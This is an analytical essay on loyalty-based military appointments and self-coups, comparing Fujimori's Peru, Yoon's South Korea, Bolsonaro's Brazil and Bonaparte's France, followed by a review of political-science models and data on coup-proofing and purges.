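If Fujimori decided to close Congress only after it rejected his decrees in the winter of 1991–92, then he did not remove Panizo or Fernández Dávila in 1990 with that in mind. He may at first have been protecting himself against a coup, and found later that the army would also act for him. The Corte Suprema held that Hermoza took part in planning the self-coup from the start, but did not say when the planning began. The appointments of December 1991 fit a plan for April 1992 well, but those of 1990 could have served almost any ambition, so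 they don't show that he was already planning a self-coup.

### What the press had warned of

Peruvians had ample warning before the self-coup that something was wrong. On 13 August 1990, sixteen days after the inauguration, the magazine Caretas published an article that called Montesinos a new Rasputin. In June 1991, Rospigliosi writes, Montesinos offered the magazine's director, Enrique Zileri, inside information if Zileri would leave him alone. Zileri refused and asked for an interview, and Montesinos sued him the next day over the Rasputin article. Caretas put the dispute on its cover. After the self-coup, a court fined Zileri and gave him a suspended sentence of a year and a half.

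Most of the press was more cautious than Caretas, which Rospigliosi calls an exception. He says that Ricardo Uceda, who edited the magazine Sí, had to resign with his whole team after challenging Montesinos. Rospigliosi wrote for Caretas, so he had some reason to flatter it.

The warnings about Montesinos concerned his past and his influence, but there were also predictions that the president would close Congress. Mauceri reports that the military purges fed rumours of a coup, already called an "autogolpe", and that the government strongly denied them. In early 1991 a group of retired officers added to the rumours by calling for a joint civilian and military government. Mauceri wonders in hindsight whether they were testing opinion on someone's behalf. The Christian Science Monitor commentary says that the coup "could have been anticipated" and that some Peruvian journalists had warned it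 was imminent, though it does not name them.

Palmer, writing in the same month, says that Fujimori surprised both his compatriots and the world. Bernard Aronson, the senior American diplomat for Latin America, was in Peru that weekend and had an appointment with Fujimori the next day, which he would hardly have made if Washington had expected the announcement. The coup could still be a surprise even though people had been talking about an autogolpe since 1991, because a rumour that has circulated for a year without coming true gives no particular reason to expect it on a given Sunday. The decrees, issued nearly five months before the coup, and Hermoza's promotion, three and a half months before it, were firmer signs, and both were public.

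### The morning of 5 April

The commanders of the army's five military regions met at army headquarters in Lima at nine that Sunday morning. Montesinos and Hermoza told them that Shining Path was about to take power unless the government took extraordinary measures. Montesinos did most of the talking, using videos, photographs and diagrams, and concluded that the armed forces had to close Congress, take control of the courts and remove any other obstacle to the war.

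Rospigliosi maintains that this was a deception and that the SIN knew better. According to Guzmán's papers and computer files, the insurgents had about 300 organised fighters in Lima, or fewer than 2,000 people including supporters, against at least 100,000 soldiers and police. The movement's "popular army" had about 150 rifles nationwide, excluding the Huallaga valley, for which Guzmán had no figures. Shining Path could still kill many people and spread panic, as it was then doing in the capital, but it could not have seized the state.

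The account of the briefing comes from Robles, who attended it but had reasons to be hostile. *Peru's Presidential Circle Embroiled in Death Squad Dispute* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that in May 1993 he accused Hermoza and Montesinos of links to death squads and took refuge in the American embassy. Having gone along with the self-coup, he might also prefer to remember that Montesinos had misled him. The Corte Suprema accepted the central fact, finding that Hermoza called together the regional commanders and the army's high command just before the coup, announced the decision and assigned each man his task. Robles was a witness at the trial, so the court's finding may not be fully independent of his account.

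If the account is right, the meeting did much of what Singh calls "making a fact". Each commander heard the plan from the head of the army, in front of the other four, and could see that nobody walked out. Anyone with doubts had only hours to sound out his colleagues before Fujimori went on television that day.

The briefing also suggests that the purge had not made officers unconditionally obedient, since Montesinos and Hermoza thought it worth preparing slides and a false emergency to persuade them. Robles was plainly no blind loyalist, yet he was still serving as a general a year later. The purge seems to have secured the top of the army and removed the likeliest leaders of a refusal. Fujimori relied on the chain of command and on officers' existing impatience with civilian politicians to bring along the rest of the army. Troops and police backed him at once, put politicians and journalists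 under house arrest, and posted guards around the main media buildings.

### The retired generals' counter-coup

On 13 November 1992 the government announced that it had stopped a plot to overthrow and kill Fujimori, who had fled the palace and spent most of the night at army headquarters. It accused Salinas Sedó, Palomino and Pastor Vives, the three generals Hermoza had retired when he took command, of leading the plot. The government said they meant to prevent the election, nine days later, of an assembly that would write a new constitution. Pastor told reporters before his arrest that the charge was "totally crazy", because retired generals with no troops could not take the palace and the army's headquarters. Mauceri accepts that there was a conspiracy and says it included serving officers. He says its aim was to remove Fujimori and restore the 1979 constitution.

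This is the best evidence that the purge removed officers who might have refused. An officer willing to risk prison to reverse the self-coup would presumably have been willing to take the smaller step of refusing an order to carry it out. The inference is uncertain, because the three had lost their careers in the meantime and may have acted partly out of resentment. Salinas Sedó, at least, still described Fujimori in 1999 as a civilian who had usurped power with the support of the armed forces (*Influencias y consecuencias de la politica en la administración*).

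Pastor's defence also explains why the attempt was so weak. Salinas Sedó had commanded the region around the capital in July 1990, but by November 1992 he and the other two had to find serving officers willing to move troops for them. Those officers were under a commander who answered to Fujimori, and an intelligence service watched them for disloyalty. Mauceri reports considerable unease among officers over the high command's closeness to the president, and says the government contained it through surveillance and better living standards for senior commanders.

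On the day of the plot the government also published a decree that gave Fujimori control over the dismissal and assignment of every officer above the rank of lieutenant. The Los Angeles Times suggested that the decree may have provoked the attempt. Before the self-coup he had concentrated on a few top posts, but he now controlled almost the whole officer corps. Officers could also lose their careers for objecting to less than the self-coup itself. *Civil-Military Relations and a Democratic Peru*, in its introduction to General Alberto Arciniega, credits him with the best record of any Peruvian general against the insurgents. After he protested that the authorities were holding arrested officers alongside common criminals, the army forced him out and took away his bodyguards, and he went into exile in Buenos Aires.

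## Did chosen commanders obey in South Korea, Brazil and France?

In Peru, Fujimori's army commander supported the coup, and most of the officers under him followed. Three other presidents chose their commanders and later wanted their help in breaking the constitution. In South Korea, the four generals whom Yoon Suk Yeol had promoted in 2023 all acted on his declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024, but martial law lasted only about six hours. In Brazil, two of Jair Bolsonaro's three service chiefs refused to help him in late 2022, and he never issued his decree. In France, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's new war minister and Paris commander gave him control of the capital in December 1851, and he ruled until 1870.

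### Yoon's appointments of 2023

Yoon, a conservative president, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. In the autumn of 2023 he made Park An-su the army's chief of staff and gave three other generals commands that mattered for control of Seoul. Lee Jin-woo took the Capital Defense Command, which guards the city. Kwak Jong-geun took the Special Warfare Command, which includes the army's special forces. Yeo In-hyung took the Defense Counterintelligence Command, which looks for spies and disloyalty in the armed forces. Special counsel Cho Eun-suk, the independent prosecutor who led the main investigation, regards these four as the team Yoon assembled to carry out martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection Concludes 180-Day Probe* (2025).

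It is unclear whether this was a loyalty purge. Cho's case concerns the new commanders and offers little evidence on whether Yoon doubted the men they replaced. South Korea also rotates such commands regularly, which could explain the vacancies.

The best evidence that Yoon cared about obedience comes from an officer outside this group. Admiral Kim Myung-soo had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, in November 2023. He reportedly told investigators that on 29 November Yoon asked him whether he would do anything Yoon ordered. Kim said he would follow orders that were just, and Yoon became furious. Miami Herald's *Ex-President Yoon made preparations for martial law since late 2023* (2026) reports that a second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, made the account public in June 2026. Kwon's team did not rule out that Yoon was trying to recruit Kim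 for martial law. But Yoon doesn't mention martial law in the account, which is one man's recollection relayed by prosecutors.

If Kim remembered correctly, he had shown Yoon that he might refuse, but Yoon kept him. Kim was still chairman two weeks after the failed attempt, when he toured the border to show that the forces were ready, according to DW's *South Korea military faces scrutiny amid officer arrests* (2024). Yoon made Park the martial law commander instead, although the office that planned for martial law was in the Joint Chiefs' headquarters. We don't know whether Kim's answer was the reason. If it was, Yoon bypassed a potential refuser without dismissing him, and outsiders looking for dismissals would have missed it.

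### Did Yoon choose them for martial law?

Cho's team says Yoon was planning martial law before he made the appointments. Its main evidence is a notebook kept by Noh Sang-won, a retired general and former head of military intelligence who helped plan the operation. The notebook contains a memo on who should hold various commands, and prosecutors say the October 2023 reshuffle matched it, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law* (2026).

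The Seoul Central District Court rejected this reading on 19 February 2026, when it sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Segye Ilbo's *부정된 '노상원 수첩'*, which draws on the 1,253-page judgment, sets out the reasons. The judges could not tell when Noh had written the notes. The notes named Yeo and Park but not Kwak or Lee, and the prosecution could not convincingly explain why. Police had found the notebook on a desk in Noh's mother's home twelve days after martial law, and the judges thought a conspirator would have hidden such damaging evidence better. They concluded that Yoon had become more and more fixated on the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts, and had resolved by about 1 December 2024 to subdue the Assembly by force.

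The date of the notes matters most. If Noh wrote down the names before the reshuffle, they are strong evidence of a plan, but if he wrote them afterwards, he was only recording public appointments. The omission of Kwak and Lee is also a serious problem for the prosecution, since those two sent most of the troops to the Assembly. The argument about the desk is weaker because it assumes that Noh was careful. Yet Kyunghyang Shinmun's *윤석열 계엄모의 시기 내란 이틀 전으로 판단* reports that the same court held the preparations were too sloppy for a long-standing plan, though people can plan something for a year and still do it carelessly.

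Other courts have been more willing to accept that the plan began earlier. In June 2026, the judges who tried the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, accepted the notebook as evidence and found that preparations began in 2023, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘노상원 수첩’ 인정한 법원* (2026). In a separate trial, Yoon received 30 years for ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. Kyunghyang Shinmun pointed out before that verdict that the charge is hard to reconcile with a decision made only two days before the declaration. Kwon's team says counterintelligence command officials described preparations in the first half of 2024, but the team gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024*.

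The February judgment itself records many discussions of emergency measures before December. Extracts in OhmyNews's *윤석열 1심 판결문 대해부* describe a dinner Yoon had in spring 2024 with Yeo, Defence Minister Shin Won-sik and Kim Yong-hyun, then head of the presidential security service. Shin recalled Yoon saying that emergency measures were needed and asking whether the military should play an active part. By autumn Kim had replaced Shin as defence minister. On 9 November Kim gave a dinner for Yeo, Kwak and Lee, where Yoon joined them and said that some kind of measure was necessary. Noh visited the minister's residence about twenty times between September and the declaration, riding in the car of one of Kim's aides to avoid the checkpoint.

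It seems most likely that Yoon discussed using force for months and made the final decision late. This leaves open why he chose these four in 2023. He may have wanted commanders he trusted without yet having a use for them, much as Fujimori's first appointments could have served several purposes. Kim Myung-soo's account also fits this, because if Yoon had already picked his high command for martial law, he should not have needed to ask its most senior member whether he would obey.

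The appeal may change the court's findings. As of early December 2026, the Seoul High Court had not ruled on the life sentence. It has set its verdict for 26 January 2027, and Cho's team has again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Financial News (2026) reports that the team is appealing partly because the lower court refused to date the notebook.

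### What the four generals did on 3 December

On 21 September 2026 a different panel of the Seoul Central District Court convicted all four generals of playing important roles in an insurrection. It also convicted Moon Sang-ho, head of the Defense Intelligence Command, who had sent soldiers to the National Election Commission to seize its servers and detain its staff.

Yeo had prepared the most. His notes, described by Choi (2026) in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, covered arresting 14 prominent people, where to hold them and seizing the commission's servers. On the night of martial law, he formed a team to arrest politicians, including Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader and now president. When lawmakers were about to vote against martial law, he told the team to arrest three of these politicians first.

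The day before Yoon's announcement, Lee Jin-woo wrote a memo about sealing off the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit. He sent his troops there as soon as Yoon made the announcement. Shortly before the vote, Yoon told him to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry the members out, and Lee passed the order down. Lee claimed in court that his order had referred to unidentified terrorists, but his soldiers' testimony contradicted him. He had also told his men to go unarmed.

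Kwak sent special forces to the Assembly, the opposition's headquarters and the election commission, and the judges thought he had done the most to try to stop the vote. He then turned against Yoon faster than the others. He submitted a written confession on 9 December and repeated his account at Yoon's impeachment trial and in the criminal courts.

Park's part was different, because the judges found too little evidence that he knew of the plan before Yoon made him martial law commander that night. He then issued a decree that banned all political activity and asked the chief of police to close the Assembly. The police, who had already blocked the gates once, now shut out everyone, including Assembly members. But Park refused to let the special forces use tasers and blank rounds. He told the court that his superiors had forced him. The judges answered that even if the defence minister had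 mentioned the crime of disobeying orders, Park knew there was no war or similar emergency and could have advised Yoon against the decree, according to Lee Min-young (2026), in *‘계엄 가담’ 軍지휘부 중형*.

*Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (Korea Times, 2026) gives the sentences, and *징역 18년... 여인형만 유리한 사정 안 봐줬다* (OhmyNews) gives the judges' reasons for leniency.

| Commander | Years sought | Years given | What counted in his favour |
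|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | 30 | 18 | Nothing |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | 30 | 15 | He sent his troops unarmed and they used no force |
| Moon Sang-ho, intelligence | 20 | 12 | He did not lead the plan, and his men detained nobody |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | 25 | 10 | He took no part in the planning and refused tasers and blanks |
| Kwak Jong-geun, special warfare | 20 | 9 | He confessed early and testified consistently |

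These were first-instance sentences, and a later Supreme Court ruling may affect them. On 19 November 2026 the court sent back the case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, and narrowed the test for insurrection. Previously, it was enough that a defendant was aware the constitutional order might be subverted. Prosecutors must now show that he aimed at that result or accepted it, as Hankyoreh21's *한덕수 판결, 헌정 파괴의 큰길을 내다* (2026) explains in an analysis hostile to the ruling. Park's conviction seems the most vulnerable to this change, because the trial judges relied on a finding that he was at least dimly aware of the decree's purpose. Yeo's detailed notes make the same defence much harder for him.

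### Where the orders stopped

All four chosen generals therefore obeyed, but they depended on their subordinates for results. Yeo's team arrested nobody, and Lee's soldiers carried no lawmaker out of the chamber. The judges attributed both failures to passivity among the troops and resistance from citizens, and gave Yeo no credit for either. Chun In-bum, a retired lieutenant general, told DW that senior officers had failed to shield the rest of the army from politicians but that "the soldiers' hearts were not in it".

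Some officers below the top generals also obeyed. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces unit, and Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who commanded an airborne brigade, both brought their men to the Assembly. In August 2026 the same district court sentenced Kim to 12 years in prison and Lee to 10 years for his part in the blockade, according to Yoon Jun-ho (2026), in *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야*. Compliance seems to have weakened at the last step, when soldiers facing unarmed people had to decide how hard to push.

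Some ministers refused openly, but this did not stop the commanders or their troops. Yoon had called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several have testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The constitution requires the prime minister and the relevant ministers to countersign a declaration of martial law, but none had signed when Yoon announced it on television. When someone then told the ministers to sign before they left, the finance, foreign and health ministers protested and walked out, and two more followed within minutes. The missing signatures later helped the courts find the declaration unlawful.

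Lawmakers stopped the attempt. Enough of them got past the soldiers and police to form a quorum, and all 190 present voted to lift martial law. The troops left soon after the vote. Martial law lasted about six hours in all, according to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). South Korea's constitution gives the Assembly the right to demand that martial law end, so a commander who withdrew could now say he was obeying the law. The vote was also public, and every officer knew that the others had seen it, so the Assembly had done what Singh calls making a fact.

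The timing of the troop deployment may have mattered as much as the commanders' willingness to obey. Prosecutors quote Yoon telling Lee that he had wanted to move the troops before the declaration but that "everyone opposed it". If the quotation is accurate, even the men who went along with martial law had objected to part of the plan, and their objection gave the lawmakers time to reach the building.

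### Brazil's new chiefs split

Bolsonaro's changes of March 2021 look more like a loyalty purge than Yoon's do. Bolsonaro, a former army captain, had given many government jobs to officers but wanted more open political support from the forces. On 29 March he dismissed his defence minister, Fernando Azevedo e Silva, a retired general, who wrote in his farewell note that he had preserved the armed forces as institutions of the state. The commanders of the army, navy and air force all left the next day, the first time since military rule ended in 1985 that all three had left together over a dispute with a president. The army commander, Edson Pujol, had said publicly a few months earlier that soldiers did not want to be part of politics.

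General Walter Braga Netto became defence minister. Bolsonaro gave command of the army to General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, the navy to Admiral Almir Garnier and the air force to Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior. A year later Braga Netto left to run for vice-president, Nogueira replaced him as minister and General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes took command of the army. By the time Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, he had appointed the defence minister and all three service chiefs.

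In December Bolsonaro and Nogueira showed the chiefs draft decrees that used emergency powers to overturn the result. Brazil's Supreme Court found in September 2025 that Garnier put the navy at Bolsonaro's disposal, while Freire Gomes and Baptista refused. Much of this rests on the testimony of the two who refused. Baptista told the court that at a meeting on 14 December he asked whether the document would stop the elected president from taking office, and then refused to accept a copy. He also said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him. Freire Gomes remembered a milder warning about the legal consequences, and Garnier denied offering his forces. The two witnesses had an interest in showing that they had resisted, but they agreed on the main point, and Bolsonaro never signed a decree, which fits their account.

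The panel of five justices convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Braga Netto received 26 years, Garnier 24 and Nogueira 19. Luiz Fux dissented, holding that the court had no jurisdiction and that the evidence did not show Bolsonaro attempting a coup. His objection was more about criminal liability than about whether the chiefs had turned Bolsonaro down.

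Of the three service commanders, only the navy's agreed. The navy has marines, but it could not have held Brasília, São Paulo and the state capitals without the army's help, let alone against the army. Bolsonaro had much less than a third of the military support he needed, because the army's agreement was close to indispensable.

Some officers below the chiefs were willing to go further. Active colonels circulated a letter to press Freire Gomes into acting, and members of the army's special forces planned to kill Lula, his running mate and a Supreme Court justice. The court convicted several of these officers in November 2025. Prosecutors said General Estevam Theophilo, who headed the army's land operations command, had agreed to move troops if Bolsonaro signed a decree. That would have bypassed Freire Gomes, but the court acquitted Theophilo for lack of evidence. In messages, Braga Netto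 urged allies to attack the two chiefs who had refused and to praise Garnier.

It is hard to say why the 2021 purge produced an army chief who refused. Bolsonaro had to choose among the highest-ranking generals, who had spent four decades in the same institution as Pujol. Such men could support him in ordinary politics and still balk at cancelling an election. Also, until December 2022 nobody had asked Freire Gomes to do anything that would show whether he was obedient or only friendly.

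### How Bonaparte won the Paris garrison

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon, won France's presidential election in December 1848. The constitution barred him from immediate re-election after his four-year term, and a monarchist majority controlled the Assembly. General Nicolas Changarnier, also a monarchist, commanded the regular troops in Paris and the city's National Guard, so he was the man most likely to defend the Assembly against the president.

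The quarrel became public in the autumn of 1850. At military reviews at Satory, near Versailles, some cavalry regiments shouted "Vive l'Empereur!" as they passed the president. The infantry stayed silent, as General Neumayer had told them to, and Bonaparte removed him. Changarnier responded with an order forbidding soldiers to shout political slogans under arms. In early January 1851 he assured the Assembly that it had the right to call on troops for its own protection. Bonaparte dismissed him days later and split his command between two generals, one for the regular troops and one for the National Guard.

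The politician Adolphe Thiers responded to Changarnier's removal by telling the Assembly that the Empire was already made, and the Assembly passed a vote of no confidence in the ministers. Bonaparte replaced the ministers but did not bring Changarnier back. In July the Assembly also failed to reach the three-quarters majority needed to let Bonaparte stand again, so he had to leave office in 1852 or break the law.

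Bonaparte spent the following months finding commanders. General Bernard Magnan took over the Paris army that summer. Bonaparte wanted a war minister with no ties to Paris politicians, so his aide Émile Fleury went to Algeria to look for one. Fleury recommended Armand de Saint-Arnaud, then only a brigadier. Saint-Arnaud earned promotion in a campaign in the Kabylia mountains and became war minister in late October 1851. Bonaparte had built up his candidate's record before appointing him, which made the choice look more normal than it was.

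In November the Assembly's administrators proposed a law to confirm its right to summon troops directly. Saint-Arnaud opposed it and had copies of an older decree on that right taken down in the barracks. The left feared the monarchists more than the president and helped defeat the proposal. About a week later Magnan gathered some twenty generals of the garrison and told them he might soon need their complete obedience, which they promised. Magnan had asked Bonaparte not to tell him the date, and wanted only a proper order from the minister when the time came.

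The order came on the night of 1 December. Before dawn police arrested Thiers, Changarnier and several other generals who sat in the Assembly, and troops occupied the Assembly building. More than two hundred deputies met in a district town hall, voted to depose the president and appointed a general to command the troops. The soldiers outside arrested them. On 4 December troops fired on crowds on the boulevards and killed at least two hundred people. Tens of thousands rose in the provinces, mainly in the south and centre, and the army put them down too. A year later Bonaparte was emperor, and both Saint-Arnaud and Magnan were marshals of France.

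### Which levels a president can reach

A president can quickly replace generals, but not the colonels, sergeants and conscripts they depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an order to clear a parliament must pass from a commander to a field officer to the soldiers at the door, and that each level carries it out with probability 0.7. The order then succeeds about a third of the time, as with the three Peruvian commanders. A loyal general who obeys with probability 0.95 raises that to 0.47. Even a general certain to obey raises it only to 0.49, because the two lower levels both carry out the order only about half the time. South Korea in 2024 looks like this case, since Yoon had enough obedience from his top commanders but too little from the ranks below them.

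The reverse happened in Brazil. Some colonels were ready to act, but they needed an order from the top of the army to bring the rest with them, and Freire Gomes would not give one. A single general in the right post stopped the attempt before any soldier had to choose whether to obey. The three-level sum gives each level equal weight, so it understates his importance. He refused early, and only to the president in private, which was far easier than refusing would be for a captain inside a parliament building with his colonel on the radio.

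In France, both the chosen commanders and the men under them obeyed, but the outcome differed from South Korea's mainly for reasons other than the generals' loyalty. Magnan had secured promises from the generals directly below him a week in advance, in one another's presence. Many soldiers admired the Bonaparte name, and their officers were prepared to order them to fire. Bonaparte also had the Assembly's leaders arrested before they could call a session. Yoon announced his intentions on television while the lawmakers were still free, and his commanders ruled out much of the force needed to keep them from voting.

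Obedience in these cases was therefore a matter of degree. Park issued an illegal decree but withheld tasers, and Lee sent his men unarmed but then passed on an order to remove lawmakers by force. A president who picks commanders for loyalty may learn that they will act for him, but not how far they will go. Bolsonaro found out from his army chief before signing anything, but Yoon did not find out until helicopters had landed on the Assembly's lawn.

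## What does research on coup-proofing find about promoting officers for loyalty?

Political scientists have studied loyalty promotions for decades, usually in research on coup-proofing, which concerns how rulers stop their own armies from overthrowing them. Most of the data come from dictatorships. This research does not test whether loyal officers will help an elected president close a parliament, so applying it to the danger of a self-coup, as in Seoul or Brasília, is an inference. A leader attempting a self-coup needs officers to leave their barracks, whereas a ruler who fears a coup can be satisfied if they stay there.

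### Why loyalty costs ability

Rulers who choose subordinates for loyalty tend to get less able ones, a claim known as the loyalty–competence trade-off. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin first modelled it formally in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Sonin explained the main idea in a Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013): competent subordinates tend to recognise a ruler's weaknesses and change sides. He called the model a "toy model", which can illustrate a mechanism but not give precise forecasts.

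To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a plotter asks the vizier, the ruler's chief deputy, for help. Half of all plotters are strong and half are weak. With the vizier's help, strong plotters win 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent. Without it, they all fail. A vizier who joins a winning plot gets 10, one who joins a losing plot gets nothing, and one who turns the plotter away keeps his salary.

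A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects any plot to succeed 60 per cent of the time. Betrayal is worth 6 to him, so any salary above 6 keeps him loyal. A shrewd vizier, who can tell them apart, values a weak plotter's offer at 3 and a strong plotter's at 9. If the ruler pays 7, the ignorant vizier stays loyal, but the shrewd one joins every strong plotter, and the ruler falls in 45 per cent of cases. Keeping the shrewd vizier loyal takes a salary above 9, so the ruler should hire him only if his ability is worth at least 3 more than the ignorant vizier's.

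Most viziers would fall between these two. If a vizier judges plotters correctly with probability q, where 0.5 is guesswork, the salary needed to keep him loyal is 3 + 6q. A ruler who can afford only 7 can safely employ only a vizier who is right less than two-thirds of the time.

Harsher punishment makes the problem worse. If a failed traitor loses 5 instead of getting nothing, the ignorant vizier's price falls from 6 to 4, but the shrewd one's falls only from 9 to 8.5, because he rarely joins a plot that fails. The shrewd vizier then costs 4.5 more than the ignorant one, up from 3. In later work, Egorov and Sonin describe a similar problem with repression. It reduces the threat to a ruler but makes losing power worse for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty. His better-informed subordinates then have no chance of stopping a disastrous decision.

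In this example, political judgement is the kind of competence that makes an officer risky to employ. A skilled artillery officer with no idea who would win a power struggle would be as safe to employ as an unskilled one. The trade-off applies to military skill only if skilled officers also tend to have better political judgement, or have some other reason to be less loyal.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, offers such a reason. In each of his model's many periods, the ruler hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate, who then chooses how loyal to be. That choice determines the ruler's chance of survival. A subordinate who loses his job may find another under the next ruler. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a job is worth 10, and that the next ruler would rehire a competent subordinate with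 probability 0.6 and an incompetent one with probability 0.1. If the ruler falls, the competent subordinate expects to lose 4 and the incompetent one 9, so the incompetent one has more reason to keep the ruler in power.

In Zakharov's model, rulers who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Rulers hire incompetent people more often when they care more about the future or gain less from competence. The model therefore gives no reason to expect long-serving dictators to run better economies.

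In a newer model by Zhaotian Luo, Scott Gehlbach and Spencer Pantoja, the threat comes from the deputy himself, and the ruler can choose not to have one. As Gehlbach explains in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, most rulers in this model choose a deputy of middling ability. Weak rulers may do without a regular deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because keeping one loyal would cost too much. Very able rulers can accept very able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. The trade-off between loyalty and ability is therefore a tendency that depends partly on the ruler's own strength, and a ruler who appoints someone talented may still have weighed loyalty.

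Evidence from real governments fits the models but is mostly indirect. In *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014) studied how long cabinet ministers lasted in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. A minister's risk of losing his post rose at first, then fell once he was entrenched. They argue that leaders' concern for their own survival explains much of the widespread incompetence in these governments. But the pattern of dismissals could have other causes, and findings about ministers may not apply to officers, who command troops.

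### Rulers purge when their officers are weak

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, points out that a purge can cause the coup it is meant to prevent. In Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote tried to undermine Amin, then his army commander, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to follow the new chief, and the army took over within 17 hours. Many scholars have nonetheless argued that a ruler will purge his army when he most fears a coup.

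Sudduth's model has two periods. The chance that a coup would succeed today is p1, and the chance that it would succeed later, if the ruler left his officers alone, is p2. The ruler first chooses the strength of his purge, c, which reduces the later chance to p2/(1 + c). The officers see the purge and either strike at once or wait. They wait if their reduced later chance is at least as good as their chance today, so the strongest purge they will tolerate is c = p2/p1 − 1.

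If a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 today and 0.5 later, the strongest purge the ruler can carry out has strength 1.5, which reduces the later probability to 0.2. If today's probability is 0.4, the maximum strength is 0.25, and the later probability falls only to 0.4. If the officers are stronger today than they will be later, any purge would provoke them, so he leaves them alone. A ruler can at most make his officers' temporary weakness permanent. Any purge also brings him a fixed loss, so he won't purge if he would gain less than that.

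This result depends on a purge taking time to work. Sudduth assumes that dismissed officers keep their influence for a while and that their replacements need time to gain control, as happened in Pakistan. Dismissed officers who delay can lose their chance to act, as seems to have happened to the three generals retired in Peru in December 1991.

To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports to build a dataset of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. A dismissal, demotion or replacement counted as a purge if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, had criticised the ruler's policies, or had planned a coup or was suspected of planning one. The dataset has at least one purge in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. It also records the ranks affected, from ordinary soldiers to service chiefs and defence ministers.

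The main test concerns leaders who had just taken power in a coup. Other officers can see from the coup's success that enough armed men support the new ruler, so few would join a plot against him in the first months. Sudduth finds that these leaders purge most early on, when their risk of being overthrown is low. Purges are also more likely when the risk of a coup falls below the country's usual level.

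Having inherited a predecessor's officers seems unlikely to explain why new rulers purge early, because excluding officers removed for their ties to the previous leader or government still leaves purges in 303 of the 320 leader-years. The evidence on falling coup risk is harder to interpret, since a purge can itself make a coup less likely. The evidence on new rulers avoids this problem because their coups came before their purges.

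Sudduth also disputes that rulers succeed by concentrating power in secret. Other insiders usually see a purge, and sometimes the ruler wants them to. When Saddam Hussein suspected officers of disloyalty, he typically announced their names in front of their colleagues. A ruler may therefore choose a moment of strength to remove his rivals openly. Elected presidents differ because they can often dismiss a general lawfully, and the general may not be considering a coup. All three of Bolsonaro's service chiefs left in March 2021 without moving any troops.

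### What happens after a failed coup

Surviving a coup attempt can give a ruler the same kind of opening. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin study how failed coups affect personalization, the shift of decisions and appointments from a ruling group to one leader. They argue that a failed coup reveals which officers are disloyal, gives the ruler a reason to act, and makes another attempt less credible for a time. Insiders who stayed out of the plot may accept a stronger ruler because a rival faction might have removed them too.

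The data cover dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and include 139 failed coups. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz created the personalization score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by combining eight indicators in a statistical model. Four of these concern the security forces: whether the leader personally controls them, has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and has officers from other groups arrested or killed without legal process. The other four concern his control over high appointments and the ruling party.

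The score rises by an average of 0.009 in an ordinary year and by 0.06 in a year when the dictator survives a coup attempt. The main tests compare the same leader's scores in the three years before and after a failed coup, allowing for oil income, military spending, national income and growth. Timoneda and colleagues ran these tests with two lists of coups, the Colpus dataset and Powell and Thyne's.

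| What they measured | Rise using Colpus | Rise using Powell and Thyne |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, within three years | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| Security forces only | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| Security forces, leaving out purges | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| Ruling party only | 0.042 (not statistically significant) | 0.051 (not statistically significant) |
| Overall score, over the whole period | 0.042 (not statistically significant) | 0.057 (weak evidence) |

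A ruler who survives a coup will usually arrest the plotters, which could raise his score without any wider change. In the third row, which leaves out purges, the rise is smaller but doesn't disappear. The long-run estimates are weaker, so a failed coup seems mainly to speed up personalization. The evidence that rulers concentrate on the security forces rather than the party is also less firm than it looks in the table. With Powell and Thyne's coup data, the gap between the security-force and party estimates is no larger than the margin of uncertainty on the party estimate alone.

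Two placebo tests support the explanation. If any violent shock let rulers concentrate power, assassination attempts and the start of civil wars should have the same effect, but neither led to a large short-term increase. The researchers also compared 23 leaders who survived failed coups with a weighted mixture of leaders who had experienced successful coups but no failed ones. A year after the coup attempt, the survivors' scores were about 0.06 higher. This comparison is reasonable if a coup's success is largely luck, but if weak rulers are more likely to lose to a coup, some of the gap may reflect the survivors' greater strength.

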